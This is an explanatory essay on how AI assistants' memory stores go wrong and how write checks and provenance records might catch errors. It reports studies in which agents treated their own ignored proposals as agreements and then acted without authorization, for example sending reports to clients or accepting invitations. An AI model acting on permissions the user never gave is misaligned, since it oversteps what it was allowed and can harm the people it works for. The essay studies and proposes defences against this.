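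According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. To remove a saved memory, the user has to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information. They also have to clear the information from anywhere else it appears, such as the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), library files and connected apps. Deletions may not take effect immediately, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. OpenAI lists the summary as a separate place to clear, so deleting a chat may not remove what ChatGPT inferred from it.

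A user who wants to keep a question out of ChatGPT's memory can open a temporary chat, which creates no memories. OpenAI's older announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, said that temporary chats would not use memory either. By September 2026, according to AI Toolbox, a temporary chat could use existing memories unless the user chose "Unpersonalized" before the first message.

Other assistants have similar features. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) mentions a "personal context" setting in Google's Gemini, where users can enter information about themselves. But each company sets its own deletion rules, so the steps that remove a fact from ChatGPT may not work in Gemini or Anthropic's Claude.

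### Facts without their circumstances

Suppose a user asks which painkillers are safe during pregnancy because a friend is expecting a baby, and the assistant stores "user is pregnant". Nothing in the chat was false, but the record is false because the assistant left out that the user was asking for somebody else.

Other mistakes omit how often or when something happened. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied PAIR, an emotional-support companion that 19 people used for two weeks. One participant mentioned occasional activities during the setup interview, and the companion treated them as regular habits. Another reported that it treated an event from three days earlier as current, even after a correction.

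An assistant can also infer too much from a large amount of accurate information. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three agent systems on ten people's complete conversations with a companion app, 27,218 messages in all. Each system reconstructed a description of each person, which was compared with a reference description. All three scored 0.71 on a measure that combines how many of their entries were right with how many of the expected entries they found. Behnam and colleagues conclude that the systems inferred more about people than those people had revealed. In the paper's illustration, a companion congratulates a user on a job that the user was unsure about. Models also derived the reference descriptions, which people then audited, so whether an inference counts as justified depends partly on a model's judgement.

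### A suggestion recorded as an agreement

An assistant can also mistake its own words for the user's wishes. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has been invited to a friend's studio and is free that day. The assistant says it will accept, and that from now on it will accept every invitation when the user's calendar is free. In one version of the conversation, the user agrees to make this the default. In another, the user ignores this and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks. The assistant should accept straight away in the first version, but ask the user in the second.

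Chen and colleagues wrote 160 situations of this kind and placed them in invented histories of 18 sessions spanning two to five months. Each situation had five versions, in which the user accepted the proposal, ignored it, accepted it only for certain cases, accepted it and later changed it, or never received it. The researchers ran the histories through two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, and audited what the agents stored. Neither agent is one of the big consumer products. The table gives percentages for each agent with two underlying models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-Flash. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

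| | Hermes, Qwen | OpenJarvis, Qwen | Hermes, DeepSeek | OpenJarvis, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted proposals that the agent stored | 89 | 41 | 62 | 28 |
| Ignored proposals that the agent stored | 65 | 41 | 22 | 29 |
| Stored ignored proposals recorded as confirmed | 97 | 98 | 86 | 100 |
| All ignored proposals recorded as confirmed | 63 | 40 | 19 | 29 |

The paper's most striking figure is that 86 to 100 percent of the ignored proposals the agents stored ended up as apparent facts or agreements. Among all ignored proposals, stored or not, the share was 19 to 63 percent.

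OpenJarvis was about equally likely to store a proposal however the user replied. It extracts facts about the user from one turn at a time, and its records don't show whether the user accepted anything, so a stored proposal will tend to look like a fact. Hermes stored accepted proposals more often than ignored ones, but when it did store an ignored proposal, it nearly always recorded it as confirmed.

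The agents handled other details differently. When a user changed an arrangement, Hermes kept the old version in 27 to 47 percent of cases, while OpenJarvis almost never did. But when a user accepted a proposal only for certain cases, OpenJarvis kept the restriction in 4 to 11 percent of the proposals it stored, compared with 59 to 73 percent for Hermes.

The test setup probably affected how much the agents stored. Hermes reviewed its memory after every session, and the researchers had to switch on OpenJarvis's memory, which is off by default. DeepSeek-Flash labelled the stored records, but the labels that the researchers checked against human ones came from GPT-5-mini, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

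### How the wrong record leads to an action

With memory on, the agents were 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to carry out proposals the user had ignored. In a separate test of memory systems, an assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities, and the user replied by asking when their passport expired. The memory system LangMem recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks" and had chosen one. When the user later asked for another audiobook, agents based on four different models all followed this supposed preference without checking.

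Keeping the whole conversation didn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tested each situation in two versions and counted an agent as correct only if it acted when the user had accepted the assistant's proposal and asked when the user had ignored it. Agents with the full history got both right in 3 to 14 percent of pairs. In one case, an assistant had said it would send market reports to clients without approval, and the user had replied with a question about basketball. When the user later said that a report was drafted, all four agents sent it. Most of the errors with full history occurred when the evidence about the user's reply was available.

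A search can also return a proposal without the reply to it. "Make that the default going forward" contains no words about invitations, so a search for invitations is unlikely to find it. A-Mem, a system that stores linked notes on past conversations, kept enough evidence to tell accepted from ignored proposals in 94 percent of pairs, but its search never returned that evidence. Hermes could search its old sessions on demand, but did so in only 20 percent of tests with Qwen and 6 percent with DeepSeek.

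A smaller test with 40 situations found that memory systems differ in how often they store ignored proposals as preferences. Of the ignored proposals each system kept, LangMem recorded 77 percent as general preferences, compared with 10 percent for Mem0 and 2 percent for MemOS. Mem0's labels were more accurate than LangMem's, but the agent using it carried out only 20 percent of the arrangements that users had explicitly accepted.

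### Is silence a refusal?

A user who hears "from now on I'll accept invitations" and doesn't protest may have agreed, since people often agree without saying so. Chen and colleagues examined 395 proposals that assistants made in real conversations and found that users explicitly accepted only 7 percent. Users went along with another 41 percent without saying yes, for example by asking for the next step. They neither acknowledged nor built on 24 percent. An assistant that acted only on an explicit yes would have to ask very often.

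A user who goes along with one action hasn't authorized a permanent rule. If the assistant offers to register a user for in-person sessions and the user replies by asking for the class schedule, they have probably accepted that registration, but not every future one. It also matters how hard a mistake is to correct, and an unwanted audiobook is easier to put right than a report sent to a client.

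Some of the people who checked the benchmark thought an assistant could act without approval if it explained what it had assumed. Under that more lenient rule, the score for Hermes with Qwen rose from 21 to 37 percent of pairs. The other scores barely changed, so the strict rule doesn't explain most of the failures.

The researchers' remedy adds a separate ledger that records who proposed an arrangement, whether the user accepted it, and where it applies. The agent consults the ledger before it takes a consequential action. Across ten combinations of model and memory, this reduced the rate of unauthorized actions from 22–57 percent to 8–13 percent, but the agents still got only 36 to 56 percent of pairs right. Even these results may overstate how well the method works, because the ledger's categories (confirmed, limited in scope, pending, revised, rejected) closely match the versions in the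 benchmark, and real conversations would often be harder to classify.

### Corrections that did not last

PAIR let its users correct it, and in interviews, six of the 19 participants said that the companion had taken in their feedback. Nine described corrections that didn't persist, or said that they had eventually stopped correcting it. *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports the same numbers, also from a two-week deployment with 19 participants and 1,093 sessions, so both papers appear to describe the same nine people.

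One participant saw an improvement only after making a correction two or three times. Another got an appropriate response to a clarification, but the companion didn't retain it. A user who gets such a response has good reason to think the problem is solved. When users give up on correcting the companion, a developer who counts corrections would see fewer of them and might conclude that the memory had improved.

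PAIR's design probably explains some of the failures. After each evening session, a model condensed the memory to at most 150 words. It kept up to three recurring themes, the two most recent corrections, the results of earlier advice, and one line for each of the previous four days. A third correction could therefore push out the first. A morning conversation also wouldn't be in the memory that afternoon, which fits one participant's complaint about having to repeat everything on the same day. Quan and colleagues didn't test these explanations.

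Few problems reached the feedback form. According to the logs, participants entered text in the correction box in 44 sessions, or 4 percent. In seven of these, they said they couldn't judge the companion's understanding, and only eight of the other 37 corrections concerned memory. The companion asked for a correction only when a participant rated its understanding at 4 or below on a seven-point scale, so a wrong memory in an otherwise good conversation would go unrecorded.

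The participants were aged 18 to 33 and mostly familiar with AI, and PAIR's memory was much smaller than a commercial assistant's is likely to be. The nine reports are evidence that corrections can fail in ordinary use, but they don't measure how often that happens in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

A correction made in a chat also changes different copies of the error than one made in the settings. Telling ChatGPT that a fact is wrong may fix the current answer without changing every stored entry. Editing the entry in the settings leaves the old conversation in place, and Xiao and colleagues found that restoring only the memory left about 30 percent of an error's effect.

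### Old preferences in new recommendations

A stored preference may be accurate for months before the user's tastes change. *From Recall to Forgetting* tests this with simulated users whose preferences, activities and goals change over periods of a week to three months. In one case, a user had switched from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent still recommended a historical biography.

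The researchers inspected 25 wrong recommendations from the best-performing memory agent and traced 16 to an old preference that the agent should have stopped using. Another seven came from retrieving only some of the relevant preferences. Because the sample contained only errors, it doesn't show how often the agent's recommendations were wrong. Outdated memory was mainly a problem for recommendations. Incomplete retrieval caused 18 of 25 errors when agents had to recall information, and all 25 when they had to combine facts.

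Most memory tests check only whether an answer includes the right information, so an answer that mixes old and new preferences can get full marks. The benchmark's score subtracts a penalty for outdated information:

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

P is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, and F is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. The weight λ is the share of checked facts that are outdated. For example, if an answer must include three current facts and leave out one outdated one, but it includes all four, then P is 1, F is 0 and λ is 1/4, so the score is 0.75.

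The average penalty for six memory agents grew from 18.2 points with one week of conversation to 29.5 with three months, out of a possible 300 across the three kinds of task. For models without a memory system, the penalty fell from 32.6 to 17.8, but only because the longer histories did not fit into their context and they lost old and current facts alike. All six memory agents used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers, so a current assistant may do better.

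Newer models show the same tendency in other tests. Behnam and colleagues report that all 25 models tested on HorizonBench, a benchmark of changing preferences, disproportionately chose the user's old preference.

An assistant can also use an accurate memory when it has no reason to. In the ten real conversation histories, only 3.4 percent of a random sample of user messages needed anything from outside the current thread. Behnam and colleagues then gave models the same earlier messages, labelled either "memories" or "earlier messages". On messages that could be answered without any history, the "memories" label made the models refer to earlier conversations more often, by 10 to 14 percentage points. If the same increase applied to 1,000 ordinary messages, of which about 966 don't need the past, it would add roughly 100 to 135 needless references. Any of these could bring an outdated or mistaken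 record into an answer.

### The right to correct an inference

In the European Union, users have legal rights over such records in addition to the controls an app provides. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Article 15 lets people obtain the data an organization holds about them, and Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay. The right of access matters because an app may not display every inference it uses.

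These duties can cover inferences as well as facts the user supplied. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data can include opinions and assessments that relate to a person. The entry "User is pregnant" is therefore personal data even if a model guessed it. The case arose under the law that preceded the GDPR, but that law defined personal data in much the same way.

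Inaccurate inferences can be harder to identify. *Nowak* ties accuracy to the purpose for which an organization collected the data. A log stating that the assistant once suggested author-read audiobooks accurately records the conversation, but a profile stating that the user prefers them is inaccurate if the user never said so. The user and the company may disagree about what counts as correcting a looser judgement, such as "user is anxious about work".

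The GDPR also lets people complete incomplete data with a supplementary statement. Adding such a statement to an assistant's memory may not be enough. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, models often repeated an old fact even though the newer one was in the same prompt. To be effective, a correction would have to stop the assistant from using the old entry.

### What users gain from memory

The memories that caused unauthorized actions also reduced needless questions. With memory on, Hermes and OpenJarvis asked users to confirm things they had already agreed to 6 to 24 percentage points less often. Hermes with Qwen handled accepted arrangements appropriately in 61 percent of cases with memory and 21 percent without. It handled ignored proposals appropriately about as often either way (67 and 68 percent), which seems to conflict with the increase in unauthorized actions. Perhaps unauthorized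 actions replaced some other mistakes, or the two measures cover different cases. If every error counts equally, memory did more good than harm for this agent, but users may mind an unauthorized purchase more than an extra question.

People also liked a companion that remembered the right things. One PAIR user had started going to a café after work instead of going straight home, and was pleased when the companion later remembered this and said it was a good change.

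In a larger trial, however, memory made little difference to users' ratings. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots for daily conversations about relationships over five days. One chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, one received a profile based on a survey, and one received no personal information. Among the 992 people in the analysis, those with either personalized chatbot rated it as knowing them better than those with the unpersonalized one did. But people whose chatbot had memory didn't feel closer to it than people whose chatbot had no personal information, or find it more useful, competent or appropriate in its responses. They didn't regret sharing information with it any more either. Ratings of closeness, usefulness and competence rose over the five days in all three groups, so repeated use had a clearer effect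 than memory.

Memory may have had few chances to be useful, because each day had its own assigned topic and the trial lasted less than a week. It could be much more useful in an assistant that helps with a long project or needs to remember a food allergy. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't vary whether the memories were correct, so the trial can't show how users react to wrong ones.

Memory did appear to affect some behaviour that the ratings did not capture. Over the five days, participants' disclosure of personal information increased faster with the memory chatbot than with the impersonal one. In a final task, they also accepted more of the memory chatbot's plausible suggestions, though not more of its impossible ones. These results were exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons, so some could be due to chance. If they hold up, people tell an assistant more about themselves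 when it remembers them, which gives it more material for mistaken inferences.

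## Which wrong entries can be refused when they are written?

Correcting a stored mistake is hard even for a user who knows the truth, so it would be better to keep the mistake out of the store. A write check tests a proposed entry before the store commits it, but few memory systems have one. Of the 87 works that Ding and colleagues count as dealing with validation, most only filter records at retrieval, after they have been stored.

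When an agent writes an entry, an ordinary program can use a set of rules to check its form, such as whether it parses and whether that agent may change that field. Checking whether the entry is true requires evidence from outside the entry.

### Checking an entry's form

*PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a blackboard that agents can't write to directly. At the start of a task, an agent called the Architect writes a schema for the shared state and lists the fields that each other agent may read or change. Every later change goes through four steps.

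1. An agent reads the part of the state it needs and proposes a patch, a short piece of JSON that names a field and the change to make.
2. A program with no language model in it checks the patch's syntax and the agent's permission to write to that field.
3. The program applies the patch to a temporary copy of the state and checks the copy against the schema and any other rules for the task.
4. If everything passes, the copy becomes the shared state. If anything fails, the shared state stays as it was and the program logs the reason.

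A patch can also state the value the agent expects to find, which works much like a version check. Permissions protect labels as well as content. For example, one agent may be allowed to add draft claims while only a verifier can change a claim's status, so an agent that guessed a column name can't mark its guess as verified.

Zhang and colleagues injected 200 instances of each fault into PatchBoard, a plain blackboard, and a structured blackboard that stored JSON without PatchBoard's full set of checks. The table shows the percentage that got into the shared state.

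| Injected fault | Plain blackboard | Structured blackboard | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | 81 | 23 | 0 |
| Wrong field or type | 76 | 18 | 0 |
| Write without permission | 68 | 52 | 0 |
| False claim | 70 | 66 | 43 |

PatchBoard's zeros follow from its rules, as long as its program has no bugs and the Architect wrote a sound schema. The results for the 200 false claims are more informative. Structure alone kept out only eight more than the plain blackboard did, and PatchBoard still accepted 86. Its program can't check whether a claim is true, so the verifier probably caught the other 114, although the experiment doesn't isolate the verifier's effect.

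In the sales-report example, a patch that sets the buyer column to `customer_id` would pass every step, because the planner is allowed to write to that field and the value is text, as the schema requires. A stricter schema could accept only column names that exist in the database, and would then reject this false entry as malformed. But the planner could still choose the wrong column from the list, and for most facts, nobody can list the valid values in advance.

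A test on 240 questions from HotpotQA, which require evidence from several documents, showed the same limit. PatchBoard and the two systems it was compared with had similar accuracy, and Flock, a blackboard system without PatchBoard's checks, made the fewest unsupported claims. But on the household chores in ALFWorld, PatchBoard completed 84.6 percent of 630 runs, compared with 61.6 percent for Flock. Refusing bad patches explains only part of that lead, because success fell about as much when Zhang and colleagues let agents see more of the state as when they removed the patches and schema. All these results come from one model, qwen-plus.

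### Comparing an entry with its source

To test content, Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, compare an entry with the text it came from. Suppose a document says that Alice graduated in 2012 and an agent proposes to store 2015. The gate gives a language model the document and the entry, and asks how strongly the document supports the entry, from 0 (unsupported or contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). It repeats the question and takes the average:

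p̂(m | c) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

Here m is the entry, c is the source text, s₁ to s_K are the ratings, and K is normally 5. The gate admits the entry if the average rating is at least 0.7. For example, ratings of 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 average exactly 0.7, so they would be enough.

Repeating the rating adds little. In a test on synthetic data, using ten ratings instead of one changed the share of admitted entries that were correct by at most 1.3 percentage points. The benefit comes from comparing the entry with the source, and a model that misreads the source once will often misread it again.

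On that synthetic data, the gate cut the share of wrong entries in memory from 50 to 1.2 percent and kept every correct one. Zhang and Li treat this as an upper bound. The source texts were five short passages, and some of the wrong facts included the words "which is incorrect".

They also tested the gate on two collections of conversations, LoCoMo and Multi-Session Chat. They took facts from the conversations and made a wrong version of each by changing one detail, so half the candidate entries were wrong. The gate reduced the share of admitted entries that were wrong from 50 percent to 34.1 percent on LoCoMo and 36.7 percent on Multi-Session Chat. The published rates imply the following counts.

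| | LoCoMo | Multi-Session Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entries refused | 35 of 50 | 19 of 41 |
| Correct entries refused | 21 of 50 | 3 of 41 |

Although the two percentages are similar, the gate behaved quite differently on the two datasets. With Qwen2.5-32B, it refused most of the wrong entries on LoCoMo but also 42 percent of the correct ones, while on Multi-Session Chat it kept nearly all the correct entries but let in more than half of the wrong ones. Llama-3.3-70B did better on LoCoMo, refusing 42 of the 50 wrong entries, but it still refused 16 correct ones.

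Zhang and Li attribute the lost LoCoMo entries to facts that the conversations state only indirectly or spread over many turns. The facts in Multi-Session Chat come from explicit descriptions of the speakers. Their explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. In the conversation tests, the gate didn't reread the conversation but looked for support in the agent's memory, where Zhang and Li had already put the correct facts. Each correct candidate therefore had a matching record, and when one was lost, either the search missed that record or the model didn't recognize it as support.

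The tests measured how well the gate protects a memory that already contains the right answer, so they provide limited evidence of how it handles new facts. A gate that checks only memory may refuse a fact the agent has just learned, because no record matches it yet.

### Unsupported entries from ordinary writing

A changed date is easier to catch than many of the mistakes models make when they write memories themselves. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) examined 400 unedited memory entries. Of the 391 they could judge, 78 (20 percent) were not supported by the earlier conversation.

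In one case, the history said that Sharon Brown hoped to establish a sports academy and, separately, that she had a supportive social network. The stored entry said that she was actively building the academy with her network's support. Each part resembles something in the history, but nothing there says that she had started or that anyone was supporting this plan. (The entry could still be true, since a lack of support in the conversation doesn't make it false.)

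Three models then decided which entries to admit. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of unsupported entries admitted, followed by the percentage of supported entries admitted.

| What the model checked | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4-31B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passages the writer cited | 85 / 90 | 67 / 84 | 83 / 95 |
| Cited passages plus a search of earlier history | 81 / 90 | 77 / 97 | 90 / 97 |
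| The same evidence, with attention to each claim and relation | 77 / 91 | 59 / 94 | 88 / 97 |

Gemma's best result would only lower the unsupported share of the memory from 20 to about 14 percent. Language models supplied most of the labels behind these figures, although human reviewers agreed with 96 percent of the labels in a sample.

The wider search mainly helped entries that were valid but badly cited. The writer's citations were insufficient for 42.5 percent of entries in one collection and 51 percent in the other, and the search found the missing support for about 60 percent of those entries. A gate that checks only the cited passages can therefore refuse a true entry because its writer cited the wrong lines.

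With the wider history, Gemma and Llama also admitted more unsupported entries than before. Liu and Zhao's controlled tests suggest why. A model that sees several plausible passages about the parts of a claim can overlook that none of them establishes the connection between those parts. But a gate can't refuse every entry that combines facts from several passages, because many valid entries do so too.

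Asking the model to check more details can also make it refuse valid entries. Liu and Zhao had models confirm four additional details about valid entries, all of them true. Gemma then admitted 2.6 percent of the entries instead of 93.3 percent, and Llama admitted 35.5 percent instead of 97.4 percent. Qwen's rate barely changed. The entries and the evidence were the same in both conditions, so the extra questions alone caused the drop.

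### When agreement protects an error

Checking new entries against the store before accepting them can preserve errors already there, as the majority check that Chen and colleagues tested did.

Suppose a store has ten records of the buyer column's name, nine with `customer_id` and one with `buyer_ref`. An agent opens the database schema, finds that the name is `buyer_ref`, and proposes another record with that name. A majority check refuses this record but would accept another `customer_id` record. A check against the schema would accept `buyer_ref` and refuse `customer_id`, regardless of how many existing records have the wrong name.

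An update needs the same protection even when the stored value has been correct until now. In an example from *MemTxn* (2026), the stored return period is 14 days and an agent proposes 30. The system checks whether a separate source supports the new value. If it instead required the new value to match the stored one, it would refuse every legitimate change.

ConsistencyGate avoids the false majority when it reads the original document, because its prompt contains only the document and the proposed entry. In the conversation tests it drew its evidence from memory, which was safe only because memory contained the right facts. If memory instead contained nine records of `customer_id`, the gate would find good support for the wrong name.

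Checking an entry against a source fails if the source is wrong or has copied the error. For example, an agent that copies an incorrect `customer_id` from the plan into its notes can cite the plan as support. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested several write checks on teams of six agents, using invented scenarios in which some sources were false and some repeated others. A consistency check taken from the A-MemGuard system refused none of the false claims with Qwen3.5-9B or Claude Opus 5, 1 percent with Gemma 3 12B, and 18 percent with Llama 3.1 8B. The false claims that passed generally came with a source that supported them.

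Requiring two independent sources stopped word-for-word copies, but the check treated most reworded copies as independent. It also refused true claims more often than false ones, admitting 5 to 13 percent of true claims and 12 to 31 percent of false ones, depending on the model. Many true claims have only one source.

Li and colleagues then gave a check perfect information about which sources were copies. The check refused every copy, but when a second source independently stated the same falsehood, it admitted the claim 95 percent of the time. The researchers wrote those matching falsehoods themselves, and separate sources probably make the same mistake less often in practice. Still, detecting copies only shows how many independent sources support a claim, and those sources may all be wrong.

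A rule that trusted only sources marked as authoritative did best at keeping falsehoods out while still letting readers get useful answers. It admitted 12 to 16 percent of false claims and 13 to 48 percent of true ones. But the rule relies on the label, which can be wrong like any other field. When a reworded false copy was labeled as coming from an official register, the agent answering questions from the memory gave the false answer 70 percent of the time.

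### The cost of refusing true entries

Zhang and Li's tests understate how many correct entries the gate would usually refuse for each wrong one, because half of their candidates were wrong. If only one candidate in ten were wrong, 1,000 candidates would include 100 wrong entries and 900 correct ones. At the LoCoMo rates, the gate would refuse 70 of the wrong entries and 378 of the correct ones. At the Multi-Session Chat rates, it would refuse about 46 wrong entries and 66 correct ones.

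Refusing a correct note, like deleting one from a summary, does the most harm when the agent can't find the fact again. If a user mentions a food allergy only once, the refused note may have been the only record of it.

Refusing a true entry can also leave a false one unopposed. In Li and colleagues' experiment, an agent that could consult only the shared memory repeated a lone false entry in 97 to 99 percent of tests. When one true entry was also present, 15 percent of answers gave only the false value, and another 29 percent gave both the true and false values. An agent with no other source would be expected to repeat a lone entry, and all the tests with a competing true entry came from one type of scenario. Still, the difference suggests that a gate that refuses many true entries could make the false ones it misses more harmful.

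A store doesn't have to choose between accepting an entry and discarding it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, describe a system that can also quarantine an entry, which keeps it but hides it from ordinary readers. It runs four checks in order:

- The writer's stated confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source is highly trusted.
- The entry must be valid at the current time.
- The entry must not lose a conflict with an existing one. If two equally trusted sources disagree, the new entry goes into quarantine until the user decides.
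- The entry must not depend on another entry that is awaiting withdrawal.

Quarantine makes a wrong refusal reversible, but somebody has to review the waiting entries. At the LoCoMo rates above, they would have to review 448 of every 1,000 candidates, most of them correct. The checks would also miss the original mistake in the sales-report example. If a planner confidently writes `customer_id` into an empty field, the entry passes the confidence check and has no existing entry to conflict with.

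### Errors that arise after writing

A perfect write check would still leave some wrong answers. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traced wrong answers about LoCoMo conversations to the earliest stage that failed: writing, retrieval or composition (combining the retrieved entries into an answer).

When the conversation didn't contain the answer and the system should have declined to give one, 97.7 percent of the errors began when the system wrote an unsupported or overgeneralized entry that made the question seem answerable. For questions the conversation did answer, 63.8 percent of the errors began at retrieval, when the search missed the right entry or ranked it too low.

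Refusing bad entries would not even prevent all writing errors. Ha and colleagues count incomplete memories as writing errors, and a gate can't restore a detail that the writer left out. Attributing each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong also gives writing the largest possible share, because a later stage might have failed even if the entry had been correct.

Ha and colleagues give an example of a failure where every entry could pass a write check. An assistant has stored three entries: ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma, a friend of the user took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better, and common painkillers are suitable for headaches. When the user asks whether to take ibuprofen for a headache, the search ranks the warning below the other two entries. The assistant may then recommend a drug that is unsafe for this user.

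MemGuard keeps facts, events and procedures in separate stores. For each question, a model decides how much to retrieve from each store, and links between entries bring in related ones that the search missed. Separation alone lowered accuracy on one set of questions about personal histories from 76.3 to 69.7 percent. Adding the retrieval step and the links raised it to 79.4 percent.

MemGuard also recorded facts more accurately than other systems, scoring 89.5 percent on a benchmark of memory errors where the best competitor scored 61.9. But MemGuard used GPT-4.1-mini and the competitors used GPT-4o. When Ha and colleagues ran MemGuard with GPT-4o on a fifth of the data, it scored 74.5 percent, so more than half of the lead disappeared. MemGuard's extra work also slows writing. It took an average of 17.8 seconds to write ten entries, compared with 0.2 seconds for MemOS.

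## What does provenance record, and what can it show?

A write check happens once, when an agent proposes an entry. If the entry later turns out to be wrong, somebody has to find out how it got into the store and what agents have done with it since. In the sales-report example, the plan, code and tests were all based on one guess, but nothing in them showed this. The system could have shown it by keeping provenance, which is the record of who wrote an entry and what they derived it from.

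Database researchers worked out much of the theory of provenance before language models existed. Their task was easier because a database query specifies exactly which data it combines, whereas there is no equivalent record of how a language model used the text in its prompt.

### Why a result is there, and where its value came from

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes why-provenance, the source data that influenced whether a query result exists, from where-provenance, the place in the source that the result's value came from.

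Suppose the shop asks for the names of buyers who spent more than 100 last month, and Ada Byrne appears on the list. Her name comes from one cell in the customer table, and that cell is its where-provenance. The why-provenance also includes her orders, because without them she wouldn't be on the list. The shop should check the cell if her name is misspelled, and the orders if she shouldn't be on the list.

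A plain list of contributing rows still leaves out how they combine. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, keep this information by writing provenance as algebra. Multiplication joins sources that a result needs together, and addition separates alternatives that are each sufficient. (A semiring is a set of values with these two operations, but not necessarily subtraction or division.)

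In their example, two query results both depend on rows r and s. The provenance of one is 2r² + rs and that of the other is 2s² + rs, where 2r² means that the query can produce the result in two ways that each use row r twice. Withdrawing r is equivalent to setting it to 0. The first expression then becomes 0, so that result disappears, but the second becomes 2s², so that result survives. A list of the rows each result depends on would contain r and s in both cases, so it would not show this difference.

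The same expression has other uses, such as counting how many times the result occurs. If row r occurs five times in the table and row s once, 2r² + rs gives 2 × 25 + 5 = 55. Green and colleagues wanted such expressions so that a data-sharing system could decide which data to trust and carry deletions through to derived results.

### Two sources that turn out to be one

Suppose an agent's notes contain the claim that the buyer column is called `buyer_ref`. It has two grounds:

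- Note a records a printout of the database schema that shows this name, and note b says that nobody has changed the schema since the printout. The claim needs both.
- Note d, from a colleague's handover document, gives the same name and is enough by itself.

The provenance of the claim is ab + d. If the printout came from the wrong database, someone withdraws note a. With a set to 0 and the other notes set to 1, the expression is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, so note d still supports the claim.

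Now suppose the colleague wrote the handover document by reading the same printout together with note e, a list of recent schema changes. Then d is really ae, and the provenance becomes

ab + ae = a(b + e)

With a set to 0, this is 0 × (1 + 1) = 0, so the claim is no longer supported. Both grounds depended on the printout, although they looked independent.

This also changes how confident a reader should be. Suppose each separate note independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If d is a separate source, the claim loses all its support only when d is wrong and at least one of a and b is wrong, which happens 0.1 × 0.19 = 1.9 percent of the time. If d is right only when a and e are both right, the claim loses all its support when a is wrong or when b and e are both wrong, which happens 1 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 10.9 percent of the time. A reader who assumed in the second case that d was a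 separate source would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost six.

The algebra can also expose circular support. Green and colleagues extend it to rules that refer back to their own results and count only derivations that end in source data. Two notes that cite only each other have no derivation that ends in source data, so their provenance is 0.

The calculation is reliable only if the recorded links are accurate and complete. If the colleague never recorded reading the printout, the expression remains ab + d and the mistake stays hidden. Green and colleagues also deal only with positive queries, which contain no "not". Note b is hard to handle this way because it stays true only if nothing changes later. If someone renames the column tomorrow, the claim becomes false even though no one has withdrawn a note.

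### Entities, activities and agents

Most work by agents isn't a database query, so a general record of provenance needs other terms. *PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, has three main ones. An entity is a piece of data or another thing, such as a line in a plan. An activity is something that happens over time, such as writing the plan. An agent is a person or program responsible for an activity, so the term covers more than AI agents. Standard links between them show, for example, that an activity used one entity and generated another.

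A PROV record of the sales report would link the activity of writing the plan to the planner, to the shop owner's request that it used, and to the `customer_id` line that it generated. It would not link the activity to the database schema. This missing link is the most useful part of the record, because it shows that the planner never looked the name up, provided that the system logs everything the planner opens. The guess came from the model's training, which a link to a stored entry cannot represent.

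### Was it read, was it cited, or did it make a difference?

When a language model writes an entry, anything in its context may have influenced the result, so an arrow in a derivation graph can mean at least three different things. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes links that the surrounding program logs, links that the agent declares, and links that someone infers afterwards. These correspond roughly to the meanings in the table.

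| Meaning | How a system gets the link | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent read the entry | The program logs what enters the prompt | Mostly storage | Includes entries that had no effect |
| The agent cited the entry | The agent lists its sources | A few more tokens per entry | Names unused entries and omits used ones |
| The entry made a difference | Someone removes it and repeats the step | At least one more model call per entry tested | Misses entries that can replace one another |

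A log of what an agent read usually contains too much. If 50 entries were in the prompt and two of them mattered, 48 of the log's links are irrelevant. The log can also miss files, because agents may open them through shell commands that nobody logs.

Declared links take little effort to record and are easy to read, but Wang and colleagues rate them as the weakest, and earlier results in other systems support this. GPT-4o-mini often reported using S-Bus entries that it hadn't used, and many of the memory entries that Liu and Zhao examined cited passages that were not enough to support them. An agent's written reasoning has the same weakness because the model produces that text too, and it may mention a note that it didn't use or act on one that it never mentions.

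Testing whether an entry made a difference comes closest to answering what people usually want to know, but it takes many model calls. If the prompt has 50 entries and each test is repeated ten times to allow for random variation, testing the entries one at a time takes 500 calls, plus the repeated runs of the original step.

Even then, the test can fail in the situation the algebra describes. If a, b and d are all in the prompt, removing any one of them leaves enough support for the claim, so a tester who removes one note at a time will conclude that none of them mattered. Testing every pair would reveal this, but 50 entries make 1,225 pairs. The test also misses a hidden common source. If the colleague derived d from a, removing a from the prompt leaves the text of d in place, so the answer probably won't change. The tester would have to go back to before the colleague wrote d, remove a,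 and rerun everything from there.

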